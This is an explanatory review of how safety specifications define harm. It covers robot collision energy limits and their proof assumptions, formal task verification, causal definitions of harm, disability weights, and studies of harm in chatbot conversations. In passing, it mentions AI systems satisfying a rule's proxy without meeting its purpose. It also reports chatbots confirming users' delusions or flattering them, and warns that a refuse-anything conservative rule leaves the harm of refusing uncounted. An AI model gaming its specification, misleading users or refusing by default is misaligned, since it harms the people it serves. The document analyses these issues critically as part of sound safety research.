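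In the free-contact tests, the robot hit a pendulum weighing 1.1 to 6.1 kg, and a camera system recorded how high it swung. In 145 collisions, the pendulum never gained more energy than the limit. Thumm and colleagues take this to show that the robot's own kinetic energy was below the limit, but the swing measures only the energy the robot passed on. The robot's effective mass was 4.3 kg, so even a perfectly elastic collision would have passed only about two thirds of its energy to the lightest pendulum. The result is still reassuring, because the energy that reaches a person is what can hurt them, but the highest limit tested was 0.7 J, and some of the limits in the software are well above that.

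### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof assumes that the tracking system's error and delay, and the robot's deviation from its planned path, stay within known bounds. It also assumes that the software has a map of every object that could clamp someone. If a worker pushes an unmapped trolley up to the robot, the software could classify a clamped contact as free.

Other assumptions concern people's size and speed. The software uses body widths that 95% of people do not exceed, and the researchers assume that someone will tell the system when a particularly large person is working nearby. The software assumes that nobody moves towards the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. That is a brisk walking speed, and a hand snatching at a falling object can move faster.

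The proof also assumes that people do not move into harmful contact. The software includes human movement at 1.6 m/s when it calculates where a person could be, but not when it calculates the energy of the impact. The spring formula depends on relative speed, so if a forearm moving at 1.6 m/s hits a stationary 10 kg robot arm, the peak force is about 413 N, well above the limit of 320 N. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do to remain safe when someone runs into it. No controller could prevent that, so a proof can cover only the energy that the robot contributes.

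In SARA shield, a robot counts as safe once it has braked to a stop, but an arm that stops on top of a hand may keep pressing. Thumm and colleagues limit the first impact and leave the sustained push to a separate reaction, which began within 100 milliseconds in their tests. Yet Vorndamme and colleagues report that most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from the crushing that follows the first impact. The proof therefore covers the part of a collision that causes fewer serious injuries, although the light robots people work beside can do much less crushing than large industrial ones.

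Finally, the proof takes the energy limits as given. These are the limits for the hand:

| Shape of the tool | Clamped contact | Free contact |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J |
| Pointed corner | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J |

In free contact, the robot is allowed to hit a hand with four times as much energy when its tool is a wedge as when it is blunt, which means twice the speed for the same mass. The wedge should have the lower limit, because it concentrates the force on a smaller area of skin.

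The blunt and wedge limits differ because they are based on different harms. The blunt limit comes from the ISO standard, which aims to prevent pain, while the wedge limit comes from tests of skin damage on pigs' feet. A wedge at 2.0 J may leave the skin intact and still hurt far more than the standard allows. The researchers could have avoided this by applying whichever limit was lower, as they did for the face, where every tool has a limit of 0.11 J in free contact.

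SARA shield would enforce a limit of 2.0 J as reliably as one of 0.49 J, and the proof would be equally valid. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework for guaranteed safe AI, the reachable sets belong to the world model and the table of energy limits is the safety specification. The verifier can show that the robot stays within the limits in the table, but it cannot detect that two of those limits are based on different definitions of harm.

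### Checking a whole task with temporal logic

SARA shield checks only a fraction of a second ahead, so a designer cannot use it to find out whether the layout of a workplace will regularly bring someone's head near the robot. Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues (2018) address this limitation in *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* with SAFER-HRC, a method that searches a whole task for dangerous situations before anyone builds the workplace.

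The analyst describes the task in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order and timing of events, such as "the robot always reaches its target three time steps after leaving its home position." The model divides the workplace into locations and the task into actions, each with conditions that must hold before it can start. The robot follows its program, but the operator may start late, skip a step or do something extra.

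Other formulas define the hazards. For example, a clamping hazard exists if a robot link moves into a confined location where a hand already is. The model scores the risk of each hazard from its severity, its probability, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they could avoid it. The safety requirement is that the risk never stays above a chosen level.

If $S$ describes everything that can happen in the model and $P$ is the safety requirement, a program called Zot searches for a sequence of events that satisfies

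$$S \wedge \neg P$$

which means that the sequence is possible and violates the requirement. If no such sequence exists, the model is safe. Otherwise, Zot returns the sequence as a counterexample. The analyst then adds a protective measure, such as a lower speed in one location, and runs the search again.

Vicentini and colleagues divided a factory workplace into 69 locations and applied the method to a task in which two operators and a mobile robot arm fit parts onto pallets. The search found 27 hazards, which occurred in 60 places in the task, and 45% of them resulted from unintended behaviour. In one, an operator bends down by mistake during an inspection and the robot can hit their head. In another, an operator starts picking parts from a bin although the robot has that job. Each round of the search took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

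The researchers consider this more complete than an average manual assessment, but they did not compare it with a separate team's assessment of the same workplace. The search is exhaustive only within the model, so it could miss a hazard if the model omits an error or makes a location too large. The model also assumes that every protective measure works as intended, and its probability scores rest largely on experience and judgment.

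To keep the search manageable, the model replaces physical quantities with coarse levels, such as "none", "low", "mid" and "high" for speeds and forces. The method therefore cannot show that a contact stays below 1.3 J. SARA shield can, but it needs information about which objects might trap someone. A search of the whole task could help a designer find those objects.

The coarse levels can also hide a mistake in the definition of harm. In an example for the palm of the hand, Vicentini and colleagues set the "mid" force for a rounded contact of 5 to 15 cm² at 3,900 N, about the weight of 400 kg. Their rules assign "low" pressure to a "mid" force on a rounded surface, and the model counts the pain as negligible. Spread evenly over 15 cm², the force is 260 N/cm², which is within the range of the standard's pressure limits for the hand. But the standard also limits the total sustained force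 on a hand to 140 N, which the example leaves out. The researchers say that the values should come from pain studies and that a safety team can add further restrictions.

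## Formal definitions of harm for AI safety specifications

Engineers can write a robot's safety specification in newtons or joules because robots injure people by hitting or squeezing them. An AI system that gives medical advice or manages someone's savings can also do harm, but that harm can't be measured by any single physical quantity. Some researchers have therefore tried to define harm in general terms, as an outcome worse than some alternative.

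### Harm in the guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that an AI system must never act in a way that may plausibly harm a human. Turning this rule into a specification would require formal definitions of harm and causation. They call harm a "vague predicate" because people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against giving advice that the system believes is harmful is no easier to check, since nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

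Engineers can often define harm for a specific context. A specification for a self-driving car can include traffic rules and ban collisions, and one for an automated drug research system can limit how dangerous the molecules it identifies may be. Engineers also do not need to formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a car's camera to specify that the car must not hit pedestrians.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of specifying safety by how much protection each would give if it worked:

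| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks link some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts and humans check |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
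| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |

The energy limits that SARA shield enforces on a robot arm belong at level 3, while a general definition of harm would probably belong at level 6.

People who cannot define harm directly can use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually accompanies harm. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once someone optimizes for it. For example, some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crash-tested. An AI system that plans well could find many more ways to satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose, so Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate.

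They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. A force limit of 140 N meets this requirement, but an instruction to make people as safe as possible does not. A limit does not remove the incentives created by a system's other goals, so a robot rewarded for speed will work right up to the limit, and an error in the limit still matters.

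Even an exact definition of harm would not determine how much risk to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to include society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. A society could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. NHTSA's public rulemaking on airbags was a partial precedent, although carmakers proposed several of the numbers.

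### Harm as an outcome worse than a default

One candidate for a general definition comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Joseph Halpern was also one of Dalrymple's co-authors. The definition needs a causal model (equations for how each variable in a situation depends on the others), a utility for each outcome, and a default utility. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

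- the person's utility is below the default
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one

The default distinguishes harming someone from failing to help them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs but had no reason to expect them. The default is therefore that Robin has no clubs, and Batman has not harmed him. If Batman is instead a professional golfer who has bought clubs every season for Robin, his caddie, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and keeping them harms Robin.

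The definition also needs a careful account of causation. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without the heart attack shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow the comparison to hold some facts fixed, such as that the cannonball did not kill him. With that fact fixed, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

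Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the outcome with what a default action would have produced for the same person:

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Here a person in situation $x$ had outcome $y$ after action $a$, $U$ is the person's utility, and $y^*$ is an outcome that the default action $\bar a$ might have produced. For each possible $y^*$, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would have been no better off, and then averages these amounts. Because the amounts are never negative, a benefit to one patient cannot cancel a harm to another.

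### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate their measure with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 of 100 patients survive. According to the researchers, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

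To calculate the harm, the researchers assume that three traits occur independently: 50% of patients would recover unaided, 40% do not respond to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. This gives six groups per 100 patients:

| Patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Live | Live | Live |
| 10 | Live | Live | Die |
| 24 | Die | Live | Live |
| 6 | Die | Live | Die |
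| 16 | Die | Die | Live |
| 4 | Die | Die | Die |

Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default action. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, and treatment 2 harms the 10 patients in the second row.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm as how far the actual utility falls below the default or the utility of the alternative, whichever is lower. It takes a cure as the default and compares each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 1 harms 16 patients, who would have lived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all 20 patients it kills. The 4 in the last row count as harmed because the allergy killed them before the disease could, just as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could.

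Both methods rate treatment 1 as less harmful, but this depends on the default. The same six groups give these numbers of harmed patients for other choices:

| Measure | Default | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Richens and colleagues | Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Richens and colleagues | Treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
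| Beckers and colleagues | A cure | 46 | 16 | 20 |

If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the more harmful option. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody counts as doing no harm, even though 50 patients die. Beckers and colleagues consider this unacceptable. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, the natural baseline is treatment 1, so withholding it does harm.

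The causal model matters as much as the default. A clinical trial would show that half of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, but it could not show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. With no treatment as the default, treatment 2 harms nobody by this measure if all 20 allergic patients would have died anyway, but harms 20 if they would all have recovered, even though the survival rates are the same in both cases.

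When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm. Here the bound is the smaller of the share of patients who survive untreated and the share who die when treated, which is 20%. This estimate is cautious, but it is also 20% for treatment 1, so it no longer distinguishes between the treatments.

This example used only two utilities, 1 for survival and 0 for death. Beckers and colleagues describe a harder choice between a medication that keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, and surgery that either cures or kills. Suppose the surgery kills 10% of patients. With full health as the default, the expected harm is 0.5 for the medication and 0.1 for the surgery. But if the patient values a stable life at 0.95, the medication's harm falls to 0.05, which makes it the less harmful choice. Changing the default can also reverse the choice. If the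 patient is used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery's expected harm is 0.05.

### The same inputs in an injury limit

The people who set injury limits also had to supply a baseline, a ranking of outcomes and a causal link, but bodies and forces made some of these easier to agree on:

| Input | Contact limit for a robot | General definition of harm |
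|---|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes | Onset of pain, or an AIS level | A utility for every outcome |
| Baseline | The body before contact | A default that depends on custom and duty |
| Link from action to outcome | Tests on volunteers, cadavers and tissue | A causal model, including what would have happened otherwise |
| Acceptable amount | A limit on force, pressure or energy | A weight on harm, or a bound on it |

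The baseline for injury to a worker's finger is clearly an unbroken finger, and a researcher who breaks a specimen by dropping a weight on it knows the cause. The baseline is less obvious when a safety device causes the injury. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but NHTSA still gave extra weight to the deaths they caused.

Richens and colleagues represent this kind of preference by subtracting a penalty from the utility:

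$$V = U - \lambda h$$

The number $\lambda$, called harm aversion, sets how much more a death that the treatment causes counts than a death that it fails to prevent. At zero, the two count equally and only the outcome matters. The researchers applied this to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. The utility counted only the symptoms of the illness, so the result leaves out side effects, a common reason for lowering a dose.

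A bound on average harm is closer to an injury limit. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that gives an expert a set of possible answers. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but chooses a wrong answer with its help. The user sets a maximum for the average harm, and the method looks for settings that stay below it. The default (the unaided expert) and the utility (right or wrong) are easy to agree on because each question has a correct answer. The causal part still rests on assumptions, but they allow researchers to estimate the harm, or at least bound it, from ordinary data.

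### Disputes that the definitions leave open

People who accept the same definition of harm can still disagree about whether someone was harmed. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It steers into a safety fence instead, mildly injuring Bob. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob severely. Bob claims that with a warning he could have swerved and escaped unhurt.

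If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the definition counts the crash into the fence as harm on either account. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. The car did Bob strict harm only if the model includes a warning as an option and Bob was right about his driving. They say their analysis is meant to locate the disagreement, not to resolve it. That may help a court, which can hear both sides, but a verifier cannot prove anything without a single model and a single default.

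Each group has also found cases that the other's definition seems to get wrong. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier, but a different one would have shot him during a rescue. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the definition allows the comparison to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended medicine and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the recommendation is the default action, this does not count as harm under Richens's measure. Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the baseline here, which gives the expected answer but requires someone to notice that the baseline needs changing.

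A specification for a whole population also needs a rule for adding up harm. Beckers and colleagues suggest a penalty whenever the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the population's average by a set amount. Car safety has had a similar problem, because a limit suited to an average man can leave women with more injuries.

### Arguments that no specification can be complete

Some researchers think the difficulty goes deeper than these disputes. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, treats the true meaning of harm as a random variable $O$ and the AI's specification as another, $I$. If the meaning is ambiguous or depends on context, Young argues, then

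$$I(O; I) < H(O)$$

The left side is the information the specification carries about harm, and the right side is all the information in the concept of harm. Standard information theory shows only that the left side cannot be larger than the right. To conclude that it is strictly smaller, Young has to assume that part of the concept always lies outside the specification, which is the point in dispute.

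*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a minimum amount of information about people's true preferences that a reward function, the score an AI system tries to maximize, must contain to be safe. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Injury limits are useful because the outcomes they cover are related. If 200 N is too much for a hand, so is 300 N, so a single number can cover every larger force. The theorem is more worrying for outcomes that have no such order.

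*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives two more practical reasons for doubt. Many tasks may need specifications of more than a million lines of code, and nobody knows which specification most people would prefer. The million-line figure is a conjecture, but the disputes over defaults also show a lack of agreement about preferences.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide whether an action will cause harm. It grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. SARA shield works under such conditions because it checks only one robot's movements over a fraction of a second.

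*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the problem lies in specifications that developers fix in advance and then do not allow to be revised. Car safety supports this view, since regulators and rating programmes repeatedly changed their limits and tests as problems appeared. But they learned about many of those problems from injuries and deaths, which is a poor way to correct a specification for a system that could do irreversible damage. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help find problems earlier by criticizing proposed specifications and identifying cases in which two of them conflict.

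### Narrow and conservative specifications

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

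Dickson's main example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. To predict a new virus's effects precisely, researchers would have to simulate a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise says that such proofs would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Misinformation may be harder still, since a chatbot's developers cannot know where a user will post its answer, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

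A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that Dickson criticizes a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dalrymple's group suggests DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but no simulated body. This answers the objection about complexity only for the pathogens on the list, and the machine could still make a dangerous virus that nobody had thought to include.

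Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that a world model may be wrong. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a plan proved safe using the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps. So Dickson is right that the result is an estimate about the world rather than a certainty, and even a small error rate lowers the bound quickly over a long task.

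A conservative specification avoids some of these problems by setting conditions that are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary, so it never has to define harm exactly. For example, a DNA synthesizer could refuse every sequence that experts have not approved. Young similarly proposes hardware that restricts a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. Someone would still have to choose the limits, and injury research could help.

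If an AI system that gives advice follows the obvious conservative rule of refusing any question whose answer might hurt someone, silence becomes the default and harm caused by refusing isn't counted. Making no treatment the default for the disease has the same flaw, because a doctor could let 50 patients die and still score zero for harm.

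## Rating psychological and social harm

The causal definitions of harm require someone to assign a utility to every outcome. Epidemiologists have assigned similar numbers to illnesses since the 1990s so that they could compare conditions such as depression and a broken hand, which have no physical measurement in common. More recently, AI developers and clinicians have begun to rate the harm in conversations with chatbots.

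### From survey answers to disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury worldwide. Its researchers count the years of life lost to early death. They then multiply the years people live in poor health by a disability weight, from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death), and add the result. If 100 people live for a year with severe depression, which has a weight of 0.658, together they lose 65.8 years of health.

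A panel of health professionals, mostly from rich countries, set the original weights. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, they evaluated 22 conditions and classified the rest by analogy. Critics objected that the panel had no experience of living with conditions that mostly affect people in poorer countries.

For the 2010 version, researchers asked the public instead. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) describes interviews with 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and a web survey of 16,328 more. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier. One description, for asthma, was of someone who wheezes, coughs and gets short of breath more than twice a week and sometimes wakes at night because of it.

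The researchers inferred the distance between two conditions from how much people disagreed. If nearly everyone picks the same person as healthier, the conditions are far apart, and if opinion splits evenly, they are about equally bad. The statistical model gives each condition a value $s$ so that

$$P(\text{A judged healthier than B}) = \Phi(s_A - s_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. If 69% of people choose A, the two conditions are 0.5 apart. If 84% do, they are 1 apart.

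These distances do not show how close a condition is to death, so one version of the web survey asked people to compare health programmes. If someone thinks preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition, they rate the condition a fifth as bad as death, which gives it a weight of 0.2. The researchers used such answers for 30 conditions to convert all the distances into weights.

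This conversion is the weakest step. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, but their answers about health programmes were not valid, so it reused the earlier answers. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* also reports that web surveys of the public give low-quality answers to these questions. The evidence therefore supports the order of the conditions much better than it supports their distance from death.

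### Depression beside a broken hand

These are some of the weights in the 2013 version:

| Condition | Weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one or more fingers, not the thumb | 0.005 | 0.002–0.010 |
| Infertility (primary) | 0.008 | 0.003–0.015 |
| Broken hand, short term | 0.010 | 0.005–0.019 |
| Crush injury | 0.132 | 0.089–0.189 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.099–0.209 |
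| Severe neck pain | 0.229 | 0.153–0.317 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, treated | 0.589 | 0.415–0.748 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 0.477–0.807 |

Severe depression has 66 times the weight of a broken hand. It ranks above a treated spinal cord injury at the neck, although the intervals overlap so much that the true order could be reversed.

The weights capture suffering that the AIS leaves out. Whiplash rates only AIS 1, but severe neck pain has about the same weight as the short-term effects of a severe brain injury (0.214). The weights exclude duration, which helps explain the low weight for a lost finger. Forty years without a finger add up to 0.2 lost years of health, compared with about 0.001 for six weeks with a broken hand.

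### Objections to the weights

Small changes in wording can change a weight severalfold. In the 2010 version, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. It rose to 0.215 after the researchers added that the person has difficulty communicating and relating to other people. The 2010 version also gave the treated loss of both arms a weight of 0.044, only a third of the 0.130 for the loss of one arm. This oddity disappeared when the researchers revised the descriptions.

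King, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease on judgments*, tested how wording affected the health ratings given by 1,592 people. They added or removed a psychological, social or family consequence, such as difficulty caring for children, in 36 descriptions of health conditions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the extra information lowered the average rating by only 0.78 points. But the effect ranged from a drop of 9.1 points for a moderate brain injury to a rise of 5.2 for dialysis, so individual conditions could still be rated too high or too low if only some descriptions mention such consequences.

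King and colleagues also recount an older objection that health cannot be separated from welfare. Poor eyesight or reduced mobility may be a minor problem in one society and severely disabling in another. The survey deliberately asked who was healthier, not whose life was worse. This made a large difference for infertility, whose weight fell from 0.18 in the older version to about 0.01 once the public answered the new question. Few people would call an infertile person unhealthy, but many who want children would consider infertility a great loss. Most social harms would get even lower weights, since someone who has lost their savings or their friends may be in perfect health.

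Critics also doubt that one set of weights can suit everyone. Salomon, Vos and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.9 between the pooled results and every survey except the one in Bangladesh (0.75). But a high correlation can hide large differences in individual conditions. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports that weights from 37,318 respondents correlated highly with the global weights, yet 55 of 226 conditions differed by more than a factor of two. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) measured local weights in a poor part of Cape Town in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* reports that these weights differed significantly from the universal set.

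*Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, from the 2015 version of the study, reports finding no systematic variation in the weights between populations. Even if such variation were found, the paper would keep the global average for international comparisons, though a country could use its own weights. Using the global average is a reasonable way to keep comparisons consistent, but it is a choice of standard, much like using one crash-test dummy for every driver.

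### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

A disability weight shows how bad depression is, but not whether a chatbot caused it. Studies of chatbots start from the conversations instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Sign | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
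| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people. But rare signs are hard to count. If 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds all seven but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 17. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

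Even exact figures would measure distress rather than harm, because many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts without ChatGPT. OpenAI had more control over ChatGPT's replies, so it worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad ones. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the replies improved by the clinicians' standards, but nobody measured whether fewer users came to harm.

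### Loss of judgement in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a less familiar harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment:

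| Level | False beliefs | Delegated actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is accurate and corrects mistakes | The user stays in charge |
| Mild | It lets minor errors pass | The user asks for advice on small decisions |
| Moderate | It supports questionable beliefs | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions |
| Severe | It confirms delusions or invents information | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

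A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched the person's labels exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient test, since a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for everything except "severe". Because only one person labelled the conversations, the check cannot show whether two people would agree.

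The most common severe rating was for potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. For example, some sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

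Most users who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received positive ratings more often than average. A volunteer whose hand hurts can press a button to report pain, but a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy may thank the chatbot. User satisfaction is therefore a poor proxy for this kind of harm.

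### Agreement between clinicians

Specialists disagree about these conversations too. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to simulated users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early trial with 15 clinicians in which pairs of ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. The test's AI judge was more lenient than the clinicians. It never called the chatbot's behaviour "actively damaging", a label the clinicians used in 7% of their ratings.

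A later study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety. Agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Almost a quarter of the ratings were "high potential for harm". But the most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between opposite ends of the scale, with one clinician seeing best practice where another saw a high potential for harm, whereas doctors who disagree over an AIS code are at least rating the same physical injury.

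Better instructions may not remove such differences. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on conversations with adolescents, agreement among three clinicians was 0.55. The researchers attribute the disagreement to real differences in clinical judgement about when a safety criterion applies.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes how researchers turned clinicians' judgements into formal rules for mental-health chatbots, and proves properties of those rules. Two clinicians had labelled example messages on a five-level severity scale. They disagreed on 52 messages, including 34 where they disagreed about severity. By prior agreement, the researchers used the more experienced clinician's label as the reference. They sensibly recalculated their conclusions with the other clinician's labels, but a proof about the rules cannot show which clinician was right.

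### The search for a dose

Most of these studies have a severity scale, or at least categories. They have much less of what connects a cause to an injury:

| | Exposure | Curve | Evidence of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pressing on a hand | Force and pressure | Share of volunteers in pain at each level | Experiments |
| Disability weights | None | None | None in the weights themselves |
| OpenAI | None, only signs of distress | None | None |
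| Sharma and colleagues | Conditions such as vulnerability and attachment | Disempowerment more common at higher levels | Some users' own accounts |

The curves that Sharma and colleagues plot look most like injury risk curves. The share of conversations with potential for disempowerment mostly rises as the user's vulnerability or attachment to the AI goes from none to severe. But vulnerability describes the person, so it is more like brittle bones than the force of an impact. The same AI model also rated both quantities from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation may have raised both ratings.

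*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people who use AI for emotional support, counts participants as exposed if they report that a chatbot encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The researchers adjust for current distress and suicidal thoughts when they relate exposure to outcomes. The survey cannot establish whether the exposure or the outcome came first, and a yes-or-no measure of exposure cannot produce a curve showing how outcomes change with the amount of exposure.

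The number of people a system reaches helps in estimating total harm, but it is not a dose, because one user is no worse off when a million others join. In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond suggest measuring harm by its level and the scale of the system, since a slight effect on body image becomes serious across millions of users. Multiplying a disability weight by the number of patients gives a total in a similar way.

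These gaps may be a sign of a young field. Experts also assigned the first AIS ranks by consensus, and the Wayne State curve had very few data points. Pain is subjective, yet the Mainz researchers could relate it to force. Researchers can also test how chatbots affect people. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that talking to a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone. Researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that agree with them more or less often, then measure their beliefs a month later. They could not ethically run an experiment that risks causing suicide, just as they could not break volunteers' bones, and for suicide there is no equivalent of a cadaver test.

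The opposing view is that these harms depend on meaning and consent, so there is no exposure variable to find. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear a forest. The comment does no harm if it expresses that person's view, but the same words would be disempowering for someone with different values. The researchers also don't treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give up authority. A force of 140 N is the same on anyone's hand, but counting how often a chatbot "confirmed a delusion" requires judging what the user believed and what the reply meant. The effect also may not add up message by message. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across otherwise ordinary messages.

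This argument is strong against any universal dose, such as hours of use, but weaker against a risk curve for a particular harm. A doctor can diagnose psychosis without knowing whether the patient consented to the conversation, and a researcher can classify the chatbot's replies before learning the diagnosis. People would vary widely in their response, but skulls also vary widely in their response to impact, and researchers have still drawn risk curves for them.

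Loss of judgement is harder to rate, because what counts as a loss depends on the person's values. Two people might hand the same ten decisions to the same chatbot, one out of self-doubt and the other to save time for something they care about more. A curve based on the number of decisions would average the two, and a limit taken from it would restrict both.
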